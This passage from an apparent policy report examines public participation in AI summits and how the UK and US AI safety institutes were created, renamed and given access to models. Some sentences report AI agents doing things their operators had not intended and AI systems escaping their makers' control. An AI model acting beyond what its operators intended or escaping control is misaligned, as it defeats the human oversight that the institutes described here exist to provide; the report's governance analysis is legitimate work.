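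These figures measure different things. The Bletchley figure is the planned size of a diplomatic meeting (about 150 people came), and the Paris figure leaves out the thousands who went to side events. The New Delhi figure covers a week of public sessions at a large exhibition, and may count someone who came on three days three times. Even so, a tenth of that number would have far exceeded attendance at any previous summit. A student in Delhi could walk into an official event on AI governance, which a student in London could not have done in 2023.

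The organisers of the New Delhi summit's sessions shaped what visitors would have found there. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, examined the programme of 793 public events. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations ran another 35%. Universities, charities, unions, international organisations and everyone else accounted for the remaining quarter, or about 200 events.

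The most prestigious places were less evenly shared. Company heads had a "CEO Roundtable" and a place at the "Leaders' Plenary", while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no equivalent. Gupta also ran a keyword analysis, which he called rough, and found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" were common throughout the agenda, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions.

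Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group that often criticises the government, and published the article the day before the summit opened. The analysis covers only the schedule, so it cannot show what people said at the sessions. A ministry may also invite its critics to speak. But the count is good evidence about who chose the topics and speakers, and the signatories of the Bletchley open letter had wanted a share of that kind of power. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had announced the summit's goals a year earlier in Paris.

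### Who could not get in

Hickok and colleagues write that civil society was not permitted to attend the summit on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Alanoca and Okolo report the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office. Nelson praised the summit as the first that was not invitation-only, but noted that organisers had kept civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the chief executives of the big technology companies were there.

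Security for heads of state may partly explain why civil society groups were kept out of the room, but it does not explain why executives were allowed in. The AI Now Institute had already observed a month earlier that the second day of these summits was consistently reserved for closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few civil society groups present.

The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Gupta reported that hotel rooms cost up to $6,000 a night and that homeless people were evicted from the road leading to the venue. Nelson made the complaint about exclusion while speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a far-off room in the last session of the last day.

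Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* was harsher still. The organisation had documented facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated welfare system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from food, income and housing support. It argued that the summit could have served people better only if civil society and affected communities had been strongly involved on rights, and that this involvement was "woefully absent from the start". It called on governments to adopt binding rules and to create ways for the public to shape the technology.

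That criticism is too sweeping if it means that nobody outside government and business took part. The Indian government set up working groups and published their results, approved events that outside organisations held before the summit, and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Amnesty's narrower point is stronger. People who lose their food rations because of a faulty algorithm know something about AI that ministers and chief executives don't, but they had no prominent place on the programme to explain it.

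### The satellite events and the presence of poorer countries

The New Delhi summit was the first of these held in the "Global Majority", a term for the mostly poorer regions where more than 80% of people live. The location made it easier for Indians to attend and also brought in people who might never have reached Paris. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, worked with an Indian research centre to pay for four dozen academics and civil society experts from these regions to travel there.

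The two organisations also held a forum for nearly 300 people on 16 February and a meeting of more than 400 the next day, which the government recognised as an official satellite event. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* lists earlier discussions in Buenos Aires, Cape Town, Barcelona and elsewhere that fed into the recommendations from the second meeting. Civil society prepared much more slowly and carefully for this summit than it had for Bletchley.

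Alanoca and Okolo think such events are becoming the main meeting place for people who work on AI ethics and safety. They mention a symposium on participatory AI, a colloquium for researchers from poorer countries, and AI Safety Connect. These events are useful for the people who attend, but they also make it easier for governments to run the main summit as a trade fair and leave critics to talk to each other elsewhere.

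More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including China and the United States. Hickok and colleagues credit it with paying attention to wider access to AI and to countries' control over their own technology, which matter a great deal to governments without a frontier developer. They fault it for falling short on human rights and for providing no way to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments. Some of them are from the two organisations that ran the satellite meetings, so they had an interest in making participation look worthwhile. They nevertheless conclude that civil society groups are increasingly invited to speak but remain largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions, which they call a "participation paradox".

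### Asking for opinions and opening the doors

The Paris summit's organizers consulted the public but admitted few of them to the main event. Almost anyone could attend the New Delhi summit, though the government and industry had already decided most of what visitors would hear.

The Paris method produced a public record of which ideas were popular, so anyone can compare them with the statement and see that it omits human control. It is much harder to hold a host to account using a count of 600,000 visits to an exhibition, as in New Delhi. Hickok and colleagues found no defined route there by which contributions from outside government and business could reach the official outcomes, so a good suggestion from the audience depended on an official remembering it.

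Neither summit clearly reached "consult" on the IAP2 scale for the general public. Make.org promised only to pass the results on, and nobody promised to report what difference they made. The French government could have fixed this by publishing two pages on which of the 15 popular ideas it had taken up, which it had rejected and why. India would have had to do more, starting with collecting visitors' views. Some of its working groups may have come closer to "involve", but they were for experts and organisations.

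Attending a summit in person lets people do things they can't do through a website. They can ask a minister a follow-up question, and groups from Kenya and Brazil can discover that they want the same thing. For people whose governments rarely consult them about technology, a summit nearby may be the only chance they get to be heard. But the hosts of both summits did not commit themselves to considering what participants said.

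### What Switzerland plans for Geneva in 2027

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. The Swiss government has had more time to prepare than previous hosts. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a speech on the last day of the Indian summit, a Swiss ambassador said that Switzerland had not yet decided on a focus and would "discuss and develop this together with you all" (Schneider, 2026).

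An early attempt came on 1 April, when the GenAI Zürich conference and the ICT4Peace foundation held an invitation-only roundtable for 42 people, with Schneider as one of the moderators. They also collected 55 written submissions through an online form. The roundtable included people from Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Switzerland's leading technical universities, but nobody listed as representing a trade union. The organisers' report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), summarises the views from the roundtable and the submissions but does not claim that they are statistically representative.

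Participants wanted to know how the government would set the agenda and choose its guests. Some proposed citizens' assemblies, public consultations and youth tracks, and others suggested fast-track visas and payments for people from poorer countries. Participants repeatedly worried that the summit would become a "dog and pony show". The summary ends with 15 recommendations to the government, but none mentions a citizens' assembly or a public consultation. They include workstreams across Switzerland's regions, a role for poorer countries in designing the work, and industry as a "design partner".

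On 12 August the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva summit and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its goals. It expects organising the summit to cost nearly 6 million francs. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government has specified that sponsors must have no influence on the strategic direction, the official agenda or the political results. This rule answers one of the main complaints about the New Delhi summit, and none of the first four hosts seems to have made a similar one public.

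The plan for outside participation in the 2027 Geneva summit is a series of events called "Road to Geneva". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss federal communications office, promises consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, but does not list individual citizens. One approved event, described in C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, was a full-day conference on 10 November about Switzerland's dependence on American and Chinese AI. Most people who give up a working day to attend such conferences already work on the subject.

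Some signs point to wider ambitions. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that in July Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, called for genuinely multi-stakeholder processes on behalf of about 40 countries and named developing countries' participation as a theme for Geneva. The symposium on participatory AI will run alongside the summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* records that Switzerland has also backed a coalition for citizens' deliberation on AI that began at the Paris summit.

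The cost of attending a summit in Geneva could undo much of this. The city is one of the world's most expensive, and many of the people who could reach New Delhi would need a visa and a sponsor to get to Geneva. Hickok and colleagues expect attendance from poorer countries to fall unless the organisers make a special effort.

The Swiss government still has time to consult the public. The Paris website was open for about seven weeks, and Make.org published its report 17 days after voting closed, so a similar exercise starting in January 2027 would finish well before June. It would come too late to affect the theme, but the government has deliberately left room in its framework for new developments and has not yet decided what the summit should produce.

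## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

British ministers launched AISI at the Bletchley summit, and it has tested models ever since. They decided what it should study, renamed it and later abolished the department it belonged to. Parliament passed no law about any of this, and the government never held a public consultation on what such a body should be for.

### A taskforce becomes an institute

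The government consulted the public about AI regulation in 2023. It published a white paper, a statement of planned policy, on 29 March, and anyone could answer the paper's 33 questions until 21 June. The government asked whether existing regulators should apply a common set of principles, what a central team should do to support them, and how to govern foundation models, another name for general-purpose models. The white paper did not propose a state body to test models for dangerous abilities. Respondents could have suggested one, since the government asked whether other approaches to foundation models might work better, but they had no proposal for such a body to criticise.

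Ministers began building that body while the consultation was still open. On 24 April they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose first job was to build British capability and encourage safe adoption. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, a safety research team with an advisory board of AI researchers, national security specialists and a senior doctor. In late October Sunak announced that Britain would have a permanent institute, and the taskforce became AISI. Kanishka Narayan, now minister for AI, told Parliament that AISI "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*), which slightly overstates the summit's role because the taskforce already existed.

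At a UK Parliament hearing, the chair of a House of Lords committee suggested to the then AI minister that the white paper had stressed opportunity, and that policy had shifted towards safety and risk once the taskforce existed. People who replied to the consultation in April were therefore commenting on a policy that the government was already changing.

The government answered the consultation in February 2024. It had received more than 400 written responses and explained what it had concluded from them, so the exercise arguably reached the "consult" level of the IAP2 scale. But the responses were mostly about how regulators should work, and by then the institute had already been open for three months.

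Governments often set up research teams without consulting the public, and in April 2023 the UK's taskforce on foundation models seemed to be another such team. The case for consultation became stronger as the taskforce's role grew. By November it had become AISI and was choosing which dangers to look for in products that millions of people used. A short consultation on that choice would not have delayed its first tests.

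### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government had not consulted on the change.

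The original remit included bias, but it's hard to see how the new one would cover AISI's Bletchley demonstration of a model that treated working-class users differently.

There is a reasonable argument for the narrower remit. A small institute cannot cover everything, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection with their own legal powers, whereas nobody else in government could check whether an unreleased model would help someone make a nerve agent. But the organisations that signed the Bletchley open letter had asked for more attention to discrimination, and ministers gave them no chance to respond to this argument before acting on it.

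MPs and peers have since questioned whether the existing regulators are enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) begins its review of the main risks with equality and discrimination, and has a long chapter on problems with existing protections. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. AISI could not be that body in its present form, because it has no regulatory powers and its remit no longer covers bias.

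A minister who disagreed with Kyle could return bias to the institute's remit by giving another speech, since neither change requires a vote in Parliament.

### The promised law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the commitment more vaguely in the King's Speech that July. In November, Kyle said the law would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. The government intended to consult the public first, but it had not started a consultation by autumn 2025, and the plans later lapsed.

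An election is the main way in which the British public authorises policy. Labour won after promising binding rules for frontier developers in its manifesto, but ministers didn't introduce them. Few people can have voted Labour because of one sentence about AI, but the promise still gave a more specific mandate for binding rules than ministers could claim for founding the institute or renaming it.

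A consultation paper would also have shown which powers ministers wanted and which they had rejected, and companies, unions and everyone else could have argued about the same text. Without one, people outside government had to work out the government's position from speeches and newspaper articles. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. In reply, Narayan (2026) denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter about it, enclosed an article he had written for the Times, and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

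Three weeks later, by Byrne's account, senior officials admitted to his committee that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was also struggling to agree on which risks any rules should address. Public deliberation could have helped with that choice, which depends partly on which harms people mind most.

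### Life without a statute

AISI has no statutory footing, meaning that no act of parliament fixes what it must do, what it may demand or to whom it answers. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers decide its budget and remit. MPs can question the minister, and voters can eventually remove the government, but voters will be weighing many issues besides AI testing.

In July 2026 it became unclear which minister to ask about AISI. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished the technology department, which had housed the institute. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread responsibility for technology across government within days of taking office. In September ministers admitted that parts of the department still had not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech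 policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). When AISI published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, the web page's footer still described the institute as part of the abolished department. An act of Parliament would have kept the institute's duties in force during the reorganisation, though it would not have prevented the upheaval.

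In July, Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and the date then offered fell in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. On 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

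The delay may have been due only to disorganisation, since it was summer and the government was changing prime ministers. But the committee could do little about it beyond having its chair complain and make sure that the minister saw the complaint.

De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which took its longer name after the reorganisation. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. Critics of the AI companies appeared first, including former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and de Zoete appeared last, beside senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. This was accountability in Schmidt's sense, because a specific forum questioned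 the people in charge and anyone could watch.

No witness at the hearing represented a union, a consumer group or people whom an AI system had harmed. The hearing opened a longer inquiry, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced the next day. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to test what government and industry told it against "the experience of those affected", and to issue calls for evidence on particular questions during the inquiry.

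MPs had good reason to want to hear from AISI directly. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, did things their operators had not intended. On the day Byrne wrote his letter, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents. AISI stopped the work, investigated, published the results and began tightening its controls. This was a decent response, but the institute investigated itself, and no statute required it to publish anything.

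### When companies decline

Clifford, who negotiated with the companies for Sunak, told MPs in 2023 that the companies could withdraw from the testing arrangement. Months later, before the 2024 election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models before release. Rowe records in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access.

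In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. This broke no law, but Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026) also reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) described reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

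On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to models before their release. The talks had run from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

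Informal diplomacy worked, at least for a time, and the public is probably safer as a result. Narayan did not explain why access had been in doubt, which companies had hesitated or what anyone had offered them. The one model he named came from Google, which was not the company in the September headlines. Anthropic has since written positively about its continuing work with AISI. But if a country's ability to test dangerous technology depends partly on informal diplomacy at a royal house party, its citizens can't know the terms, and MPs learn of a problem mainly when a minister announces that it has been resolved.

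MPs have also had difficulty getting information from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research and published its report with parts blacked out. Byrne asked for the full text. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

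The same day, Byrne (2026) asked in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* for a confidential copy by 11 December, which meets the objection about publication. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened his worry that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Commons committees can formally call for documents, but this power is hard to enforce, particularly against a company whose headquarters and files are abroad.

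### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Clifford's later career raised a different problem. By September 2026 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it connected with AI. Anthropic then appointed him to a senior policy role, and he intended to keep his ARIA post.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She described the Anthropic job as global lobbying and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement. She also asked what would stop commercially valuable information about ARIA's projects from reaching the company, and whether ministers thought some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the chair leave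 the room.

The dispute is about ARIA, but it matters to AISI because Clifford had helped to design the voluntary system and knows how the government bargains with developers. He held no post at AISI at the time, and Onwurah's letter does not connect the appointment with Anthropic's decision, reported a few days later, to release a model without AISI's tests. The same small group of people has advised ministers, run public bodies and worked for the companies. This is partly unavoidable because few people understand frontier AI, and a government that refused to hire any of them would learn much less. But a job offer to one of the negotiators matters more in a system that depends on trust and personal contacts than it would if AISI had a legal right of access to the models.

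The affair also shows the limits of a statute, since the problem arose at ARIA even though the agency has one, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022.

### *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee has 11 members from three parties. On 18 November 2026 it published its conclusions in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praise AISI and want the government to protect both its staff and its cooperation with companies. They also point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They list ten gaps in the British system:

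1. Nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or set risk thresholds.
2. The government has no legal power to obtain models for testing.
3. Companies' safety claims go without independent verification.
4. There are too few controls on training, on containing a model, and on how a company uses it internally before release.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
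6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. The rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap concerns the public most directly. At the Seoul summit, governments left companies to write their own risk thresholds. The MPs argue that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". That would shift considerable authority from unelected company boards to ministers whom voters can remove.

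The MPs add that research, innovation and academic institutions should inform these decisions, but do not mention the public there. Readers who think Parliament's role is to represent the public will find this sufficient, though the outcome of the manifesto promise weakens that argument. AISI can estimate a risk and Parliament can debate it, but neither currently has a good way to find out how much risk people would accept after hearing the evidence.

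The committee also calls for new laws and regulation aimed at known risks. If that led to a new regulator, there would be a good reason to keep it separate from AISI. AISI learns much of what it knows by working alongside the companies' engineers, who might be less frank with a body that could fine their employer. A separate regulator could use AISI's findings and take the blame for unpopular decisions. Creating it would also require an act of parliament, so Parliament would debate its duties, which it never did for AISI.

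By convention the government replies to a committee's report within about two months, so its reply is due in January 2027. It doesn't have to agree with the report. Burnham gave a partial reply earlier, on 30 November, to the Liaison Committee, which consists mostly of the chairs of the other Commons committees. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles: human control, transparency (including rapid reporting of incidents), independent verification, and AI "for good". Byrne thought they echoed the report.

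Burnham also read out part of AISI's letter, which had arrived the day before. Its directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The reading showed that AISI has real influence despite having no powers, and the government published the letter the same day. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, and Burnham replied that these came from talks with the leading developers, AISI's advice and conversations with other leaders. He called the speech the start of "a new conversation about AI", though so far the public's role in it, under the second principle, is to be informed.

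### Why ministers resist a national law

Burnham wants countries to act together, and *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the principles as a call to other nations. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the government did not want to legislate alone because a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He told the BBC that losing access as a result of a legal step "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Reynolds said he understood the public's demand for action, but argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

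The leading developers are American and Chinese, and Britain cannot slow them down by itself. A company could also delay a British release to avoid a burdensome test, leaving British hospitals and firms without a useful product that attackers abroad could still use.

Reynolds made the argument in response to calls to slow frontier AI, and it applies directly to a power to halt deployment. It has some force against compulsory testing but very little against protecting whistleblowers in Britain. It has almost none against an act that gave AISI duties, an independent head and an obligation to report to Parliament, because such an act would require nothing of the companies. A public consultation would not cause anyone to lose access to a model either.

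The government has also been less opposed to legal powers than the interview suggests. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith is a critic, and the detailed rules would come later, so the powers may be narrower in practice.

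If Smith is even partly right, then seven weeks before Reynolds warned against a national law, ministers were asking for part of what would fill the second gap the committee identified. The government plans to consult industry on the details after Parliament grants the power, but it has announced no equivalent step for the public.

### Did speed and informality pay off?

AISI's defenders can point to what it has achieved without a statute. ARIA, which was created by statute, did not formally open until January 2023, although ministers had introduced its bill in March 2021. AISI went from a funding announcement to an institute in just over six months. Hogarth reported that the technology department employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, and AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. If the government had waited for an act, Britain would probably have had no testers of its own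 when much more capable models arrived in 2024.

Informality probably helped with recruitment too. A researcher from a leading company could join a small team that reported to people near the prime minister and start testing models within weeks. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese work on ever more powerful agents, but also describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

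The companies gave AISI access when no law required it. It seems likely, though it can't be tested, that they did so partly because AISI posed little threat to them. They might have shown a regulator less, or sent lawyers instead of engineers.

These are good reasons for how ministers acted in 2023 but weaker ones for leaving things alone in 2026, since the government has had three years to pass an act while AISI carried on working. The staff are already there, and an act could preserve the flexible hiring that attracted them. The argument about access has weakened most. Voluntary access was supposed to be more dependable than anything a law could compel, but in September one of the most important developers declined to provide it, and ministers needed weeks of diplomacy to repair the arrangement.

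Legal powers might also have failed if Anthropic had preferred to keep its model out of Britain. A fair test of the government's position would be whether companies keep submitting their most capable models when the results could embarrass them. Ministers could make that test possible by publishing a list of the models AISI had examined before release and those it had not.

Early in 2026, Narayan told a committee that Britain would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust, and that the government had to "carry the entire country with us", according to UK Parliament's transcript. The government could ask the public which harms AISI should look for first, and it needs no new law to do so. For now, the closest thing to an open invitation is the request by Byrne's committee for written evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

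## How other governments created their AI safety institutes

Britain founded AISI by ministerial decision, and most other governments, including those of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, also created their institutes by executive decision. South Korea opened its institute before giving it a basis in law. None of these five other governments appears to have asked the general public whether to create an institute or what it should study, although several were consulting on other parts of AI policy at about the same time.

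The consequences of this are clearest in the American institute, because a president with very different views on AI took office little more than a year after its creation.

### The United States in 2023

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier, and Fierce Network's *NIST seeks collaborators for consortium supporting AI safety* (2023) describes the institute as part of the response to that order. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and, like AISI, is not a regulator.

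Congress never voted on the US AI Safety Institute. NIST relied on older laws that gave it general authority to work on AI standards (partly under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020) and to sign research agreements with outside organisations.

American law did not require NIST to consult anyone either. The Administrative Procedure Act's comment requirement does not cover decisions about how an agency organises itself, and an institute that issues only voluntary guidance makes no binding rules. Federal agencies had asked for comments on AI policy earlier in 2023, but not on whether to set up a testing institute.

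The day after Raimondo's announcement, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organisations to join a group that would work alongside the new institute. NIST was recruiting collaborators and did not ask for opinions on the institute's priorities, such as whether it should look at job losses before bioweapons. The closest thing to an open discussion was a workshop on 17 November, which NIST (2023) advertised to people interested in the consortium and in "the conversation about AI safety".

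### What the consortium's members could influence

More than 280 organisations eventually joined, including companies, universities and non-profits. Applicants had to write a letter describing the role they would play, their expertise and the products or data they would bring. Those that NIST accepted then signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use for joint work with outsiders.

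The consortium's nine tasks were mostly technical. Members were to help develop guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, methods for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and tools for authenticating digital content. A broader task concerned how people make sense of AI in different settings. NIST also listed fairness and economic analysis among the expertise it wanted, so a group that worked on discrimination could take part.

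This gave members a real chance to influence methods, which matter because a benchmark that measures only whether chatbots help with chemistry won't show whether they give worse advice to poor people. But NIST had written the task list before anyone joined, and it kept control over what to do with members' work. For member organisations, the arrangement could amount to "involve" on the IAP2 scale, but for the general public it did not reach even the lowest level.

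NIST chose the consortium's members on a first-come, first-served basis from organisations that sent complete letters. This seemingly neutral rule favours organisations with staff who read the Federal Register. A nurses' union worried about medical chatbots would have had to hear about the consortium, work out what data or expertise it could offer and get a lawyer to read the research agreement. If NIST had set up a formal advisory committee instead, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would generally have required the committee to have a fair balance of viewpoints and to meet in public.

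### From safety institute to CAISI

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The institute survived because NIST's legal authority came from acts of Congress. For a few months it kept its name and a mission that the White House had rejected.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute's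 standards had always been voluntary.

Lutnick did not invite comments on the reform. The White House had taken comments on a general AI plan until March, but had not proposed this reform in its request. A visiting committee of outside experts reviews NIST's work. In slides for the committee's June meeting, NIST (2025) presented the reform as one Lutnick had already announced.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed what he called "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the testing to continue.

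MacKenzie was largely right about the testing, since CAISI went on to evaluate models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies and still studies cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Carvao was also right about the centre's purpose. It is now industry's main point of contact in the government, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says part of its job is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A body that lobbies other governments for American developers will find it harder to persuade people abroad that its tests of their models are impartial.

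That page also shows the centre's third name in three years. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has begun to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By the end of September 2026, CAISI had become CAISSI on its own website, though the older name is still widely used.

### A consortium with rules about speech

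On 29 May 2026, NIST reformed the consortium too, renaming it the NIST AI Consortium and refocusing it on innovation, adoption and the use of American technology. The 2023 founding notice said the aim was to "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", which the new founding notice from NIST (2026) shortened to "promote the development and use of AI".

NIST told existing members they did not need to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It did not publicly ask them whether they agreed with the new direction. An organisation that had joined to work on responsible use could sign or leave. Some of the earlier work survives, including a group on chemical and biological security, and one of the six new task groups is meant to gather views from many kinds of organisation on gaps in the science of AI testing.

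The new publicity rules are surprisingly strict for a group that NIST had promised would be "open and transparent". NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated in July 2026, give members a set paragraph that they may use to describe the consortium and tell them to say nothing further about it. Members may repost announcements on social media only if NIST made them first. A member that wants to publish an opinion article is to send the draft to NIST, whose press office will "review and clear" it. NIST presumably means articles about the consortium, though it doesn't say so.

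NIST may have adopted some of these rules because a company could use its membership to suggest that the government had endorsed its product. The set paragraph includes a denial of any endorsement. Companies may also speak more freely if other members can't quote them. But NIST could have just banned false claims of endorsement. Under the present rules, a charity that thinks the consortium is ignoring its evidence would break its agreement by saying so publicly.

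Individuals cannot join. Anyone who takes part, even informally, must do so through an organisation and be named in its research agreement.

### The agreements with companies

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so its access depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

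CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and it announced this afterward. So a new administration changed the terms on which the government tests the most capable American models without a vote in Congress or a request for public comment.

Congress has not passed a general law to fill the gap. As of June 2025, no federal act gave any agency broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

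### What a new government can do to such an institute

A new administration could have closed the American institute but kept it. It then changed almost everything about the institute that did not depend on Congress: its name, purpose, agreements with companies and the terms on which outsiders could help.

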